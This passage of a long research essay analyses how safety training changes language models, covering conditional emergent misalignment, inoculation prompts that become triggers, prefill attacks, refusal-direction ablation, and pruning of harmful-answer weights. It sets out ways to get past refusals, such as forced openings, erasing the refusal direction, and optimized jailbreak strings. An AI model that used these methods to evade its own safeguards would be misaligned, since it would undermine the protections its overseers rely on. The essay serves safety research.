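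Distinguishability is also an assumption. A well-behaved component might still continue an abusive text abusively, because that is what usually follows. After a few sentences the two components would then predict much the same thing, and further sentences would add little evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough. If it starts at one nat and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sentence's position, the example needs nearly 60 sentences instead of 14. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square of the position, the total never passes 1.7 nats and no prompt of this kind reaches even odds.

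A third objection is that α may be zero. The output layer gives every token some probability, but this guarantees a positive α only for texts up to a fixed length, and α could be so small that the necessary prompt would not fit into the model's context. The mixture also implies that P is at least αP₋ for every text, so if α is one in a million, the log-probability the model gives a text is at most 13.8 nats below the one P₋ gives it, however long the text is.

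Now suppose that P₋ never breaks off and that the model matches it except for a 5% chance of breaking off at every token, whatever it has read. The model loses 0.05 nats per token and passes the limit after about 270 tokens. No fixed positive α fits such a model, so the theorem does not cover it. Training a high exit probability, as He and colleagues did with cheating answers, can therefore take a model outside the theorem, which lowering α alone cannot do, as long as the exit probability stays high in unfamiliar contexts.

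The objection I would weigh most heavily is that a fine-tuned model need not update like a fixed mixture.

Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answers, so the tuned model doesn't have to react to a prompt in proportion to P₋(s)/P₊(s). It could just as well learn to refuse prompts full of abuse.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested how far fine-tuning changes only the weights of a mixture. They trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources in equal shares, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. They measured how well each model predicted a source as the prompt supplied more examples of it. They fitted the resulting curves with a formula that separates a source's prior weight from the probability the model gives to that source's symbols once it has recognized the source. A little fine-tuning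 mainly changed the prior weights, while more fine-tuning also changed the probabilities within each source.

They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts filled with examples of harmful behavior. Tuning had lowered the prior weight of the behavior but had not made the model slower to pick it up from examples. This supports the mixture model. In the fine-tuned toy models, however, curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well as the Bayesian ones, with errors near 7% in each case, so a fitted "prior" may not correspond to anything inside the network. A prompt full of examples may also teach part of the behavior as well as trigger it.

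### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, give a broader account along the same lines in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In their account, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the trained model behaves.

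One way to predict what a training example will do is to consider what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. This accounts for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on insecure code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user requests insecure code, the same answer only suggests an Assistant that follows instructions. Developers apply this idea in inoculation prompting, where they add a prompt to the training data that makes the bad behavior acceptable or expected, then leave the prompt out after training.

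In the strictest version of the account, fine-tuning is a Bayesian update. Training examples take the place of the prompt in the mixture model and raise the weight of characters who would have given those answers. If this were right, fine-tuning would leave each character's abilities unchanged, and any behavior it removed would only be suppressed. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong.

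Some of their evidence against it comes from text outside the Assistant's own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to report a coin flip, where heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, its pretrained version typically gave heads and tails nearly equal chances. A model that only predicted text would not be expected to favor either side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was given a plain list of instructions for making anthrax to continue, although the most likely continuation of the list was more instructions.

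They are also unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything. The underlying network might have goals of its own or be a neutral simulator, or later training might add a mechanism that switches between characters. They illustrate the last possibility with a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In both cases the network would still contain the facts. They expect that much more post-training could weaken the account, though they had not noticed this during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

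Some prompts also raise the entry probability without being evidence about anyone's character. Researchers have used optimization to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes a compliant Assistant more plausible. They think it exploits a flaw in the network to produce a compliant opening, which the model then continues. A defense that looks for suspicious content in prompts would cover only part of the problem.

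### Cues left over from training

The most direct evidence on which contexts bring a behavior back comes from *Conditional misalignment*, an April 2026 study of emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies: diluting the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They mostly used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models that were no longer at the frontier. Their standard test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They sampled 100 answers to each question, and another model judged them.

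To dilute the insecure code, the researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the models the eight questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that required the answer to be written inside a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
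| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

On the plain questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code. For GPT-4o at the 20% mix, adding one harmless formatting instruction multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer at least seventyfold, or by more than four nats. Under that instruction, diluting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the mix lowered the misalignment rate by less than three percentage points. These rates are averages, and results varied considerably between questions. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mix.

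The effect also occurs with other cues and with bad data other than code. Embedding the questions in a web-application template raised misalignment, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When the bad data was poor security advice, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to raise misalignment.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on good and bad data that looked almost alike. The data were recipes in which the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers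 to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

So a model has a separate entry probability for misaligned behavior in each kind of context. Training on ordinary chat can lower the probability there but leave it high for text that resembles the bad data. The paper gives a similar explanation, that fine-tuning produces both a general tendency and one tied to particular features of the prompt, and the remedies mainly reduce the general one.

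The experiments provide less evidence about execution. The judge scored finished answers, so each rate combines how often a model starts a misaligned answer with how often it carries it through. Most of these answers also require little skill. Any capable model can produce a sexist remark or bad advice, and these models presumably could before the fine-tuning. The return of such answers under a cue is therefore weak evidence about whether a difficult ability, such as designing a weapon, would survive the same treatment. To separate starting from execution, researchers would need to force the opening of the answer or edit the weights tied to emergent misalignment.

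### Good data afterwards

The second remedy worked much better than dilution. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. Under the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, concentrated in two of the eight questions, compared with zero for the original model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the cue, as did a model that received good data from a different source.

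The paper correctly describes this as surviving misalignment, but 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400. The chat examples removed nearly all the misalignment under a coding template even though they contained no such template, so the benefit spread well beyond the contexts in the training data. Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run may have left so much more misalignment because the model can lower its loss by learning which contexts go with each kind.

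### Inoculation prompts as triggers

With inoculation prompting, the prompt added during training can itself become a cue for the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues used data that makes GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler when a question asks for a particular answer format. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely gave Hitler's name when the system prompt was absent, but did so nearly 100% of the time when it was restored.

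Other prompts also triggered the behavior, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. The rate for "When roleplaying, be funny!" ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs. When the inoculation prompt was instead about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, only close paraphrases of it triggered the behavior.

Similarly, GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest. The original model and one trained on secure code did not. In a variant where users requested insecure code for teaching, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to questions with a similar classroom framing were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

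These results only partly fit the persona selection model. If a request for bad behavior fully accounted for that behavior, training should have changed the Assistant little. But the models learned to behave differently when given a system prompt of roughly the right form, and sometimes the prompt's meaning hardly mattered. A developer who did not know the training data would have trouble guessing such cues.

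### Answers the model wrote itself

Inoculation left weaker triggers when the bad answers came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues had models give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, filtered the answers, and trained each model either on its own or on another model's. They also tried this with insecure code for teaching. The table gives the misalignment rate with the inoculation prompt, or the classroom framing, present:

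| Model and data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia as a game | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia as a game | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B looks like an exception, but the filter may be partly responsible, because it can leave a model with answers that are unusual for it. In a finer test, the experimenters sorted wrong answers from five models by their probability under the model being trained. Misalignment under the cue rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% with the second least probable for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 2.7% to 15.8% for Qwen3-32B. This agrees with the gradient calculations above, because training on answers changes little if the inoculation prompt already makes the model give nearly the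 same ones.

Training on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, also reduced misalignment. After training on another model's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. When the answers came from a model that reasoned first, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included in the training data and 6.3% with the reasoning deleted and only the empty tags around it kept. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it states a harmless motive for the wrong answer. But most of the improvement must have another cause, since it occurred even without the reasoning.

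None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which has used inoculation prompting in training Claude, reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers and reasoning. Anthropic's tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they did not measure what the models would do with it present.

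## Starting the model inside the behavior

A prompt that brings a behavior back may also help the model carry it out. A prefill separates entry from execution better, because it sets z to 1 by hand. (With an image generator, the counterpart is to start from a partly formed picture.)

Suppose the behavior takes n more tokens. Let eₜ be the exit probability at the t-th of them, and let s be the chance that an answer succeeds if the model never breaks off. Then

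P(success after forced entry) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ) × s

When the model starts inside the behavior, its score no longer depends on the probability of entering it. A high score means that the model rarely exits the behavior and that its execution mechanism works, but a low score could result from frequent exits or a faulty execution mechanism.

### Alignment a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained base models. They had a compromised GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. Each chat model and its base model then read the same answers, and the researchers computed the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than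 later. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer much more than how they continued a harmful one, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

Their explanation, that a model which opens with refusals gives further training almost nothing to penalize, anticipates Young's derivation.

A small divergence at later tokens does not prove that the exit probability stayed the same, though. Raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 adds only about 0.06 nats per token, which would be easy to miss on a graph. Yet more than 99% of answers would then break off within 500 tokens. It takes sampling to find out, and Qi and colleagues did that too. They forced the first tokens of the harmful answers on Llama 2 7B Chat and measured how often it went on to produce harmful content:

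| Forced tokens | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The prefill raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from close to zero to 57%. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, so prefilling the chat model recovered most of the behavior.

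The right-hand column shows results after the same kind of training that He and colleagues later used against cheating. Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time from the first word and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to protect its general usefulness, which fell only slightly. Because these examples teach the model to stop, the low rates are evidence of a higher exit probability, not of lost knowledge.

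Another experiment forced pretrained models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. So these models could already carry through a refusal before they were trained to refuse, presumably because people who apologize and decline in ordinary text seldom then do as asked. Safety training could get most of its effect by making the model more likely to start a behavior it already had.

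### Recognizing a harmful request and answering it anyway

A forced opening might work by making the model stop representing the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score how strongly the model represents a request as harmful at the last token of the prompt.

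Forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to start its response with a short affirmative opening cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests it complied with had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for the requests it refused without the forced opening and 0.055 for harmless ones. The other three models refused at most 5% of harmful requests after the opening, and the harm scores were similarly high. In an exploratory test on one model, Kwon used 24 sets of requests in which only the user's apparent intent decided whether helping was acceptable. Refusal of the requests that the model classified as harmful in intent fell from 100% to 0%, while the classification stayed the same.

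As Kwon points out, the reading could not have changed. The model computes it before reaching the forced words, and later tokens cannot alter earlier activations. The result is still informative because it shows that the model computed a strong reading of harm for requests it then answered.

That reading does have some influence on the model's choice. Kwon also tried a weaker, noncommittal opening, after which the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. Here higher harm scores were weakly associated with refusal. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one has the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer the probe reads.

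A forced affirmative opening seems to work through ordinary text continuation, because it influences the answer whether or not the model has any refusal to overcome. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the forced words, refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. In the pretrained version of the model, which has no safety training, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text had almost no effect in either model.

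Larger models resisted somewhat better. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still refused 24% of the time after the opening, and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 15% of the time. None of the models was near the frontier.

Kwon read a sample of longer answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to check what the models wrote once they stopped refusing. Of the 48 answers that were not refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful content. The model could therefore carry out the behavior, at least to the standard of a very small model.

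Starting the model inside refusal also usually took a change at more than one token. Kwon measured how the model's activations differ between refusing and complying, then added that difference during forced answers to requests not used in the measurement. Refusal came back in 74% of cases when Kwon added the difference throughout the first half of a short continuation, but in only 13% when Kwon added it at the first token alone. A random change of the same size never restored refusal.

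### Deciding again at every token

This suggests an objection to the two-factor account, which treats entering the behavior as a single event. A model that writes one token at a time can drop the behavior at any later token, so a forced opening doesn't guarantee that the behavior will continue.

The objection is right, and how much it matters depends on the exit probability, the chance that the model breaks off the behavior at each token. If that chance is 0.01, then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of runs survive for 500 tokens. A small change can therefore stop most long outputs, but it protects much less against short ones. About 61% of runs survive for 50 tokens, and 95% survive for five, which may be enough to give a name or a password. Someone who can sample repeatedly from the same opening would get a complete 500-token answer about once in 150 attempts.

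Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this number in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They had a deliberately misaligned GPT model write long harmful answers, started other models' responses with the openings of those answers, and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. Models with ordinary safety training refused less than 10% of the time after 25 forced tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, which was more resistant, refused less than 25% of the time after 100. Models with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues still refused about 40% of the time after 500.

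A refusal rate of 40% over 50 tokens corresponds to a constant exit probability of about 0.01 per token. If that rate held, fewer than one answer in a hundred would run for another 500 tokens, so a 40% refusal rate may be a stronger safety measure than it looks.

The model's chance of stopping at each token may well not be constant. For Gemma 2 9B with recovery training, the refusal rate was about 90% after 100 forced tokens and averaged 56% after 500. These rates correspond to exit probabilities of 0.045 and 0.016 per token, so the chance falls as the harmful text gets longer. That would make sense if the training cut off its harmful examples after at most 100 tokens, as it did for Llama 2. Fine-tuning also lowers the chance of stopping. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 10%, which corresponds to an exit probability of about 0.002 per token.

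The average may also hide differences between requests. Suppose the model nearly always stops on 40% of the harmful answers and never stops on the rest. The refusal rate over 50 tokens would still be 40%, but 60% of answers would run to the end instead of 0.7%. Following the same runs for several hundred tokens would distinguish the two cases. Having a judge read the continuations would also help, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". A model that drops the subject without saying so, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the anthrax instructions, would count as having continued.

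### Adding a check from outside

Zhang and colleagues propose a defense that does not change the model's weights. In chat models, special tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, and refusal training teaches the model to refuse right after them. Partway through an answer, the defense inserts these tokens again in a separate copy of the text, which returns the model to the point where it usually either refuses or complies.

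In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted markers, and the system stops the main answer if those tokens contain a refusal. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 forced tokens. In the other version, a linear probe reads the model's activations at the markers and stops the answer if they indicate harm. The probe caught nearly 100% of harmful answers in all the open models tested, at depths up to 2,500 tokens, and rarely interrupted harmless ones.

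The probe worked much worse on the activations at the last token of the answer itself. That may be part of why models rarely stop on their own. The information that the text is harmful exists somewhere in the computation, but it is hard to read at the position where the model picks its next word.

Zhang and colleagues found harmful and harmless conversations hard to tell apart at the end of the prompt, but Kwon's probe separated them almost perfectly at that point. The results probably differ because Kwon used plainly worded requests, while Zhang's data included disguised ones, whose purpose becomes obvious only after the answer has begun.

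In the formula, the outside check raises the chance of an exit to nearly one each time it runs, but it doesn't change s. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone running the model on their own hardware can remove the check, and that the model may output a few harmful tokens before the check acts.

### Resistance to prompts and resistance to forced openings

Some training methods try to make refusal harder to break without targeting forced openings. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained a model in rounds. In each round, they found an internal direction the model relied on to refuse, blocked it along with those found in earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse.

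Their main result is that six kinds of prompt-based attack on five models had an average success rate of 1.6%. They tested forced openings separately. With 5 to 25 forced tokens, average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

Llama 3 8B accounts for most of the remaining 21.7%. After the training, forced openings still succeeded against it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 6% for the other four models. Yet it resisted prompts best of the five, with an average attack success of 0.5%. Its new ways of refusing evidently worked at the start of an answer but hardly at all afterwards. The training examples were refusals from the first word, so they didn't directly teach the model to stop midway. It is unclear why the Gemma and Qwen models learned to do so anyway, and Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need explicit training on forced openings.

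A model can also recover from forced openings but fail against misleading prompts. After recovery training, Gemma 2 9B refused about 90% of the time following 100 forced tokens. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that AutoDAN, a method that searches for fluent prompts that get past refusals, succeeded against it 94% of the time, compared with 92% before the training. A forced opening doesn't disguise the request, but a misleading prompt stays in the context for the whole answer and can lower the exit probability at every token. Measuring the exit probability with plain requests may therefore overestimate it for disguised ones.

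Preference training can affect later parts of an answer if the pairs contain complete unwanted answers, as the gradient for DPO suggested. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training pairs in stages, and measures how strongly each method suppressed the individual tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, which also resisted forced openings better. An unsafe token could become less likely because the model now prefers to refuse at that point or because it has become worse at the content, and the suppression score does not distinguish between the two.

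### Three edits to the rhyming model

The rhyming model shows what it would take to separate a higher exit probability from a lost skill. It starts a verse with probability 0.30 and rhymes well 80% of the time once started. Suppose a verse takes thirty tokens and three teams each edit a copy:

- The first team lowers the entry probability to 0.03.
- The second lowers it to 0.14 and adds an exit probability of 0.05 per token.
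- The third leaves entry alone and damages the rhyming itself, so that only 8% of verses rhyme well.

Each team then runs three tests. In the last one, the tester forces a verse and also prevents the model from breaking off. For a real model this means disabling refusal, for instance by removing an internal direction that it depends on. The table gives the share of answers that are good rhymes:

| Edit | Ordinary sampling | Forced entry | Forced entry with refusal disabled |
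|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 80% | 80% |
| Entry only | 2.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Entry plus exit | 2.4% | 17% | 80% |
| Execution | 2.4% | 8% | 8% |

Starting the model inside the behavior reveals that the entry-only edit did not remove it, but the models that score 17% and 8% on this test both look like successes. Only disabling refusal shows that the skill is intact in one of them and mostly gone in the other.

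Reading the failed answers can sometimes replace the last test. With the second team's edit, 79% of forced verses break off early, but those that reach the end still rhyme well 80% of the time. This method stops working when exits are very frequent. At an exit probability of 0.20 per token, only about one verse in 800 would reach the end, and those few might not be typical.

Disabling refusal can also give misleading results if it damages the model's language in general, because every edit will then appear to have disrupted execution. Kwon found that switching off all of a small model's attention layers ended refusal, but only because the model then produced the same gibberish for every prompt. Running the test on the unedited model as well guards against this, since that model's score should stay at 80%.

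A model may also have more than one way to refuse. When Coalson and Hong disabled individual refusal directions in four of their trained models, without forcing the opening, the models gave harmful answers only 2.5% of the time on average, and the figure for Llama 3 8B was 8.5%. Forced openings showed that Llama 3 8B could still give harmful answers, though its low rate without them could suggest that it had lost the ability. The last column of the table assumes that the tester has disabled every way the model can refuse, which is hard to confirm for a model trained to have several.

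Even 8% in that column would not rule out a damaged skill that a little retraining could repair.

### Closing the interface

A company that serves a model from its own computers can stop customers from writing the start of the model's answer. Anthropic used to let customers do so, and in *Prefill Claude’s response* it recommended writing the start of an answer to skip preambles, enforce output formats such as JSON and keep Claude in character during role-play. The feature was not available with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before answering.

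Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6. The February 5, 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform* release notes (2026) lists the change without giving a reason. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, says in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that prefill is unsupported on Claude 4.6 and later models.

Agno's software now adds a user message whenever a conversation would end on the assistant's turn. Any text supplied in Claude's name then becomes an earlier message, and the model starts a new answer after it. This resembles the defense of Zhang and colleagues, in which new turn markers restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusals. If newer Claude models respond to the markers in the same way, closing the interface not only takes away a tool but also returns the model to the position where its refusal training is strongest.

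Later Claude models restrict other ways of controlling how an answer begins. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 now accept only the default settings for sampling randomness. Qi and colleagues had found that varying such settings drew harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat for 54.9% of requests, because random sampling can by chance skip the refusal. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can no longer switch off that model's thinking or force it to start with a tool call. Anthropic presents these as compatibility changes and does not mention safety as the motive on either page.

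Closing the interface only stops customers from directly setting the opening of the model's response. They can still search for prompts that make a compliant opening likely, and the restriction does not help once the weights are public.

Anthropic has continued to test its models with forced openings, or prefills. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to them than Sonnet 4.6, though it was better on most other measures of alignment.

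## Cutting and editing the model's internals

In the rhyming example, only forcing the opening of the response with refusal disabled could show whether the model had lost the skill or still had it but often refused to use it. Running that test on a real model requires changing its internals, either by editing its activations as it runs or by setting some of its weights to zero. The same kind of edit can show which parts of the network a behavior depends on.

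### What a cut can show

The reasoning behind removing parts of a model comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer how the brain is organized from what patients can no longer do after an injury, or lesion. If a behavior fails after a part is removed, the part was necessary for it. Necessity alone is not very informative, because removing a model's output layer would also stop it from rhyming, so the researcher has to show that other abilities survive. A part is sufficient if it can produce the behavior with everything else switched off or, in a looser sense, if switching it on in a working network produces the behavior.

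If a cut stops a model from rhyming but spares its prose, the reason may be that rhyming is harder, so any damage affects it first. A double dissociation, in which one cut damages ability A but not B and another damages B but not A, rules this out. If one cut lowered only the rhyming model's probability of starting a verse, and another lowered only its success at rhyming once it had started, the two abilities would have to depend on at least partly different weights.

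### Old skills under new training

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for what remained of an old skill after fine-tuning in small models trained on artificial tasks. They trained one model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one.

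The model's old skill of counting a's apparently survived fine-tuning on a new task. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back and lowered accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call the removable part a wrapper. It acts on the old skill's output, whereas refusal keeps a skill from being used. The result was clearest when they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the original learning rate. A rate ten times higher could also disturb the old computation. In a more realistic check, they trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. The models' activations still carried information about twists, and brief retraining brought twists back faster than it taught them to a model that had never seen any.

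Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether a subset of Llama-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, was enough for the model to remember which of seven boxes held which object. They identified 72 heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average value. The model still got 66% of the answers right, the same as with all its heads intact. In three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, keeping only the same 72 heads preserved 88% to 97% of the full model's accuracy, while keeping random sets of heads gave accuracy close to zero.

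Fine-tuning on arithmetic had raised accuracy on the box task to 82%. The 72 heads could not account for all of that gain, so the training had also added components. The heads were sufficient only together with the feed-forward layers, which Prakash and colleagues left switched on. Because this fine-tuning improved the skill, the study doesn't show what happens to a skill when developers train against it.

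Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT2-medium, a small model even then, to be less toxic. Each of its feed-forward layers has 4,096 units. A unit's key vector determines when it fires, and its value vector determines which words it makes more likely. Some units make insults and swear words more likely.

After DPO, the model's average toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic units had hardly changed. Tiny changes spread over many other weights had shifted the model's activations so that these units fired less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458. (The same boost would probably make the original model more toxic too, so the close match with 0.453 doesn't prove an exact restoration.)

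DPO mostly bypassed the toxic units, although its training pairs contained whole toxic continuations and so could have led it to damage those units. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for departing from the original model favored many small changes. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which may be why Jain and colleagues found compact wrappers instead.

### The refusal direction

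Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to switch refusal off. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. At every layer, and for each token between the instruction and the answer, they averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the two averages. For each model, they kept the difference vector, r, that worked best on further examples.

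To remove the direction, they scaled r to length one, giving r̂, and subtracted from every activation x its component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

With this edit at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding r at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. So the direction was necessary for refusal and, in the looser sense, sufficient for it.

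The same edit can be built into the weights. Because it uses no examples of harmful answers, it can't have taught the models the harmful content they went on to write. For Qwen 7B, the edit raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, but it was 79.9% without that prompt. Llama 2's handling of system prompts evidently supports refusal through a mechanism that the edit doesn't remove.

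Later work has found that more than one direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and found that the directions differed. Adding any of them had much the same effect on behavior, but removing directions left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence for families of directions that can each control refusal. It also reviews evidence for a separate direction that represents harmfulness, which fits Kwon's finding that models recognize requests as harmful and answer them anyway.

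A single direction is still useful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one each from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and uses them to steer refusal.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

If refusal can be removed from a model without removing its harmful skill, it might also be possible to remove the harmful skill and keep refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

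They first scored every weight by how much it helps the model write harmful answers. Let L be the loss on a harmful answer, −log P(answer | request). The importance score of a weight W is

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −I, where the score I is W times the slope of the loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, and deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01. Weights with negative scores make the harmful answer more likely, while those with positive scores make it less likely. Orgad and colleagues left the positive-scoring weights alone. Older pruning methods ignore the sign, so they would mix the two.

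Some weights with strongly negative scores also matter for everything else the model writes. To protect them, the researchers scored weights on two sets of examples. One had 412 harmful requests, with answers the model wrote after they disabled its refusals. The other had 412 ordinary instructions with their answers. On the ordinary set they ignored the sign of the score, since a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They took the weights with the most negative scores on the harmful set as candidates, excluded any that ranked high on the ordinary set, and set the remaining candidates to zero. The protected set was 10 to 18 times as large as the set of candidates.

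The final cut covered about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 320,000 weights.

The loss covers the whole answer, including its opening words. As in the derivation for fine-tuning, it is the sum of an entry term and an execution term, so a weight can get a negative score by supporting either. The scoring method alone can't separate the two, so separating them depends on the tests that follow.

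### Harmful answers after the cut

Orgad and colleagues tested the models on 150 new harmful requests in five categories. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that measures how specific and relevant the information is, so an answer that merely doesn't refuse scores low. They used forced openings, a separate cut that disables refusal, and both together. Using both corresponds to the last column in the table of edits to the rhyming model.

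Before the cut, the three models scored 0.66 to 0.69 for harmful generation with refusal disabled. After it, with refusal disabled and the opening forced as well, Llama scored 0.35, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 0.46. The drop was therefore large in the smaller Qwen and only moderate in the larger one. On requests from the collection used to choose the weights, scores fell further, by 82% to 95%. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points.

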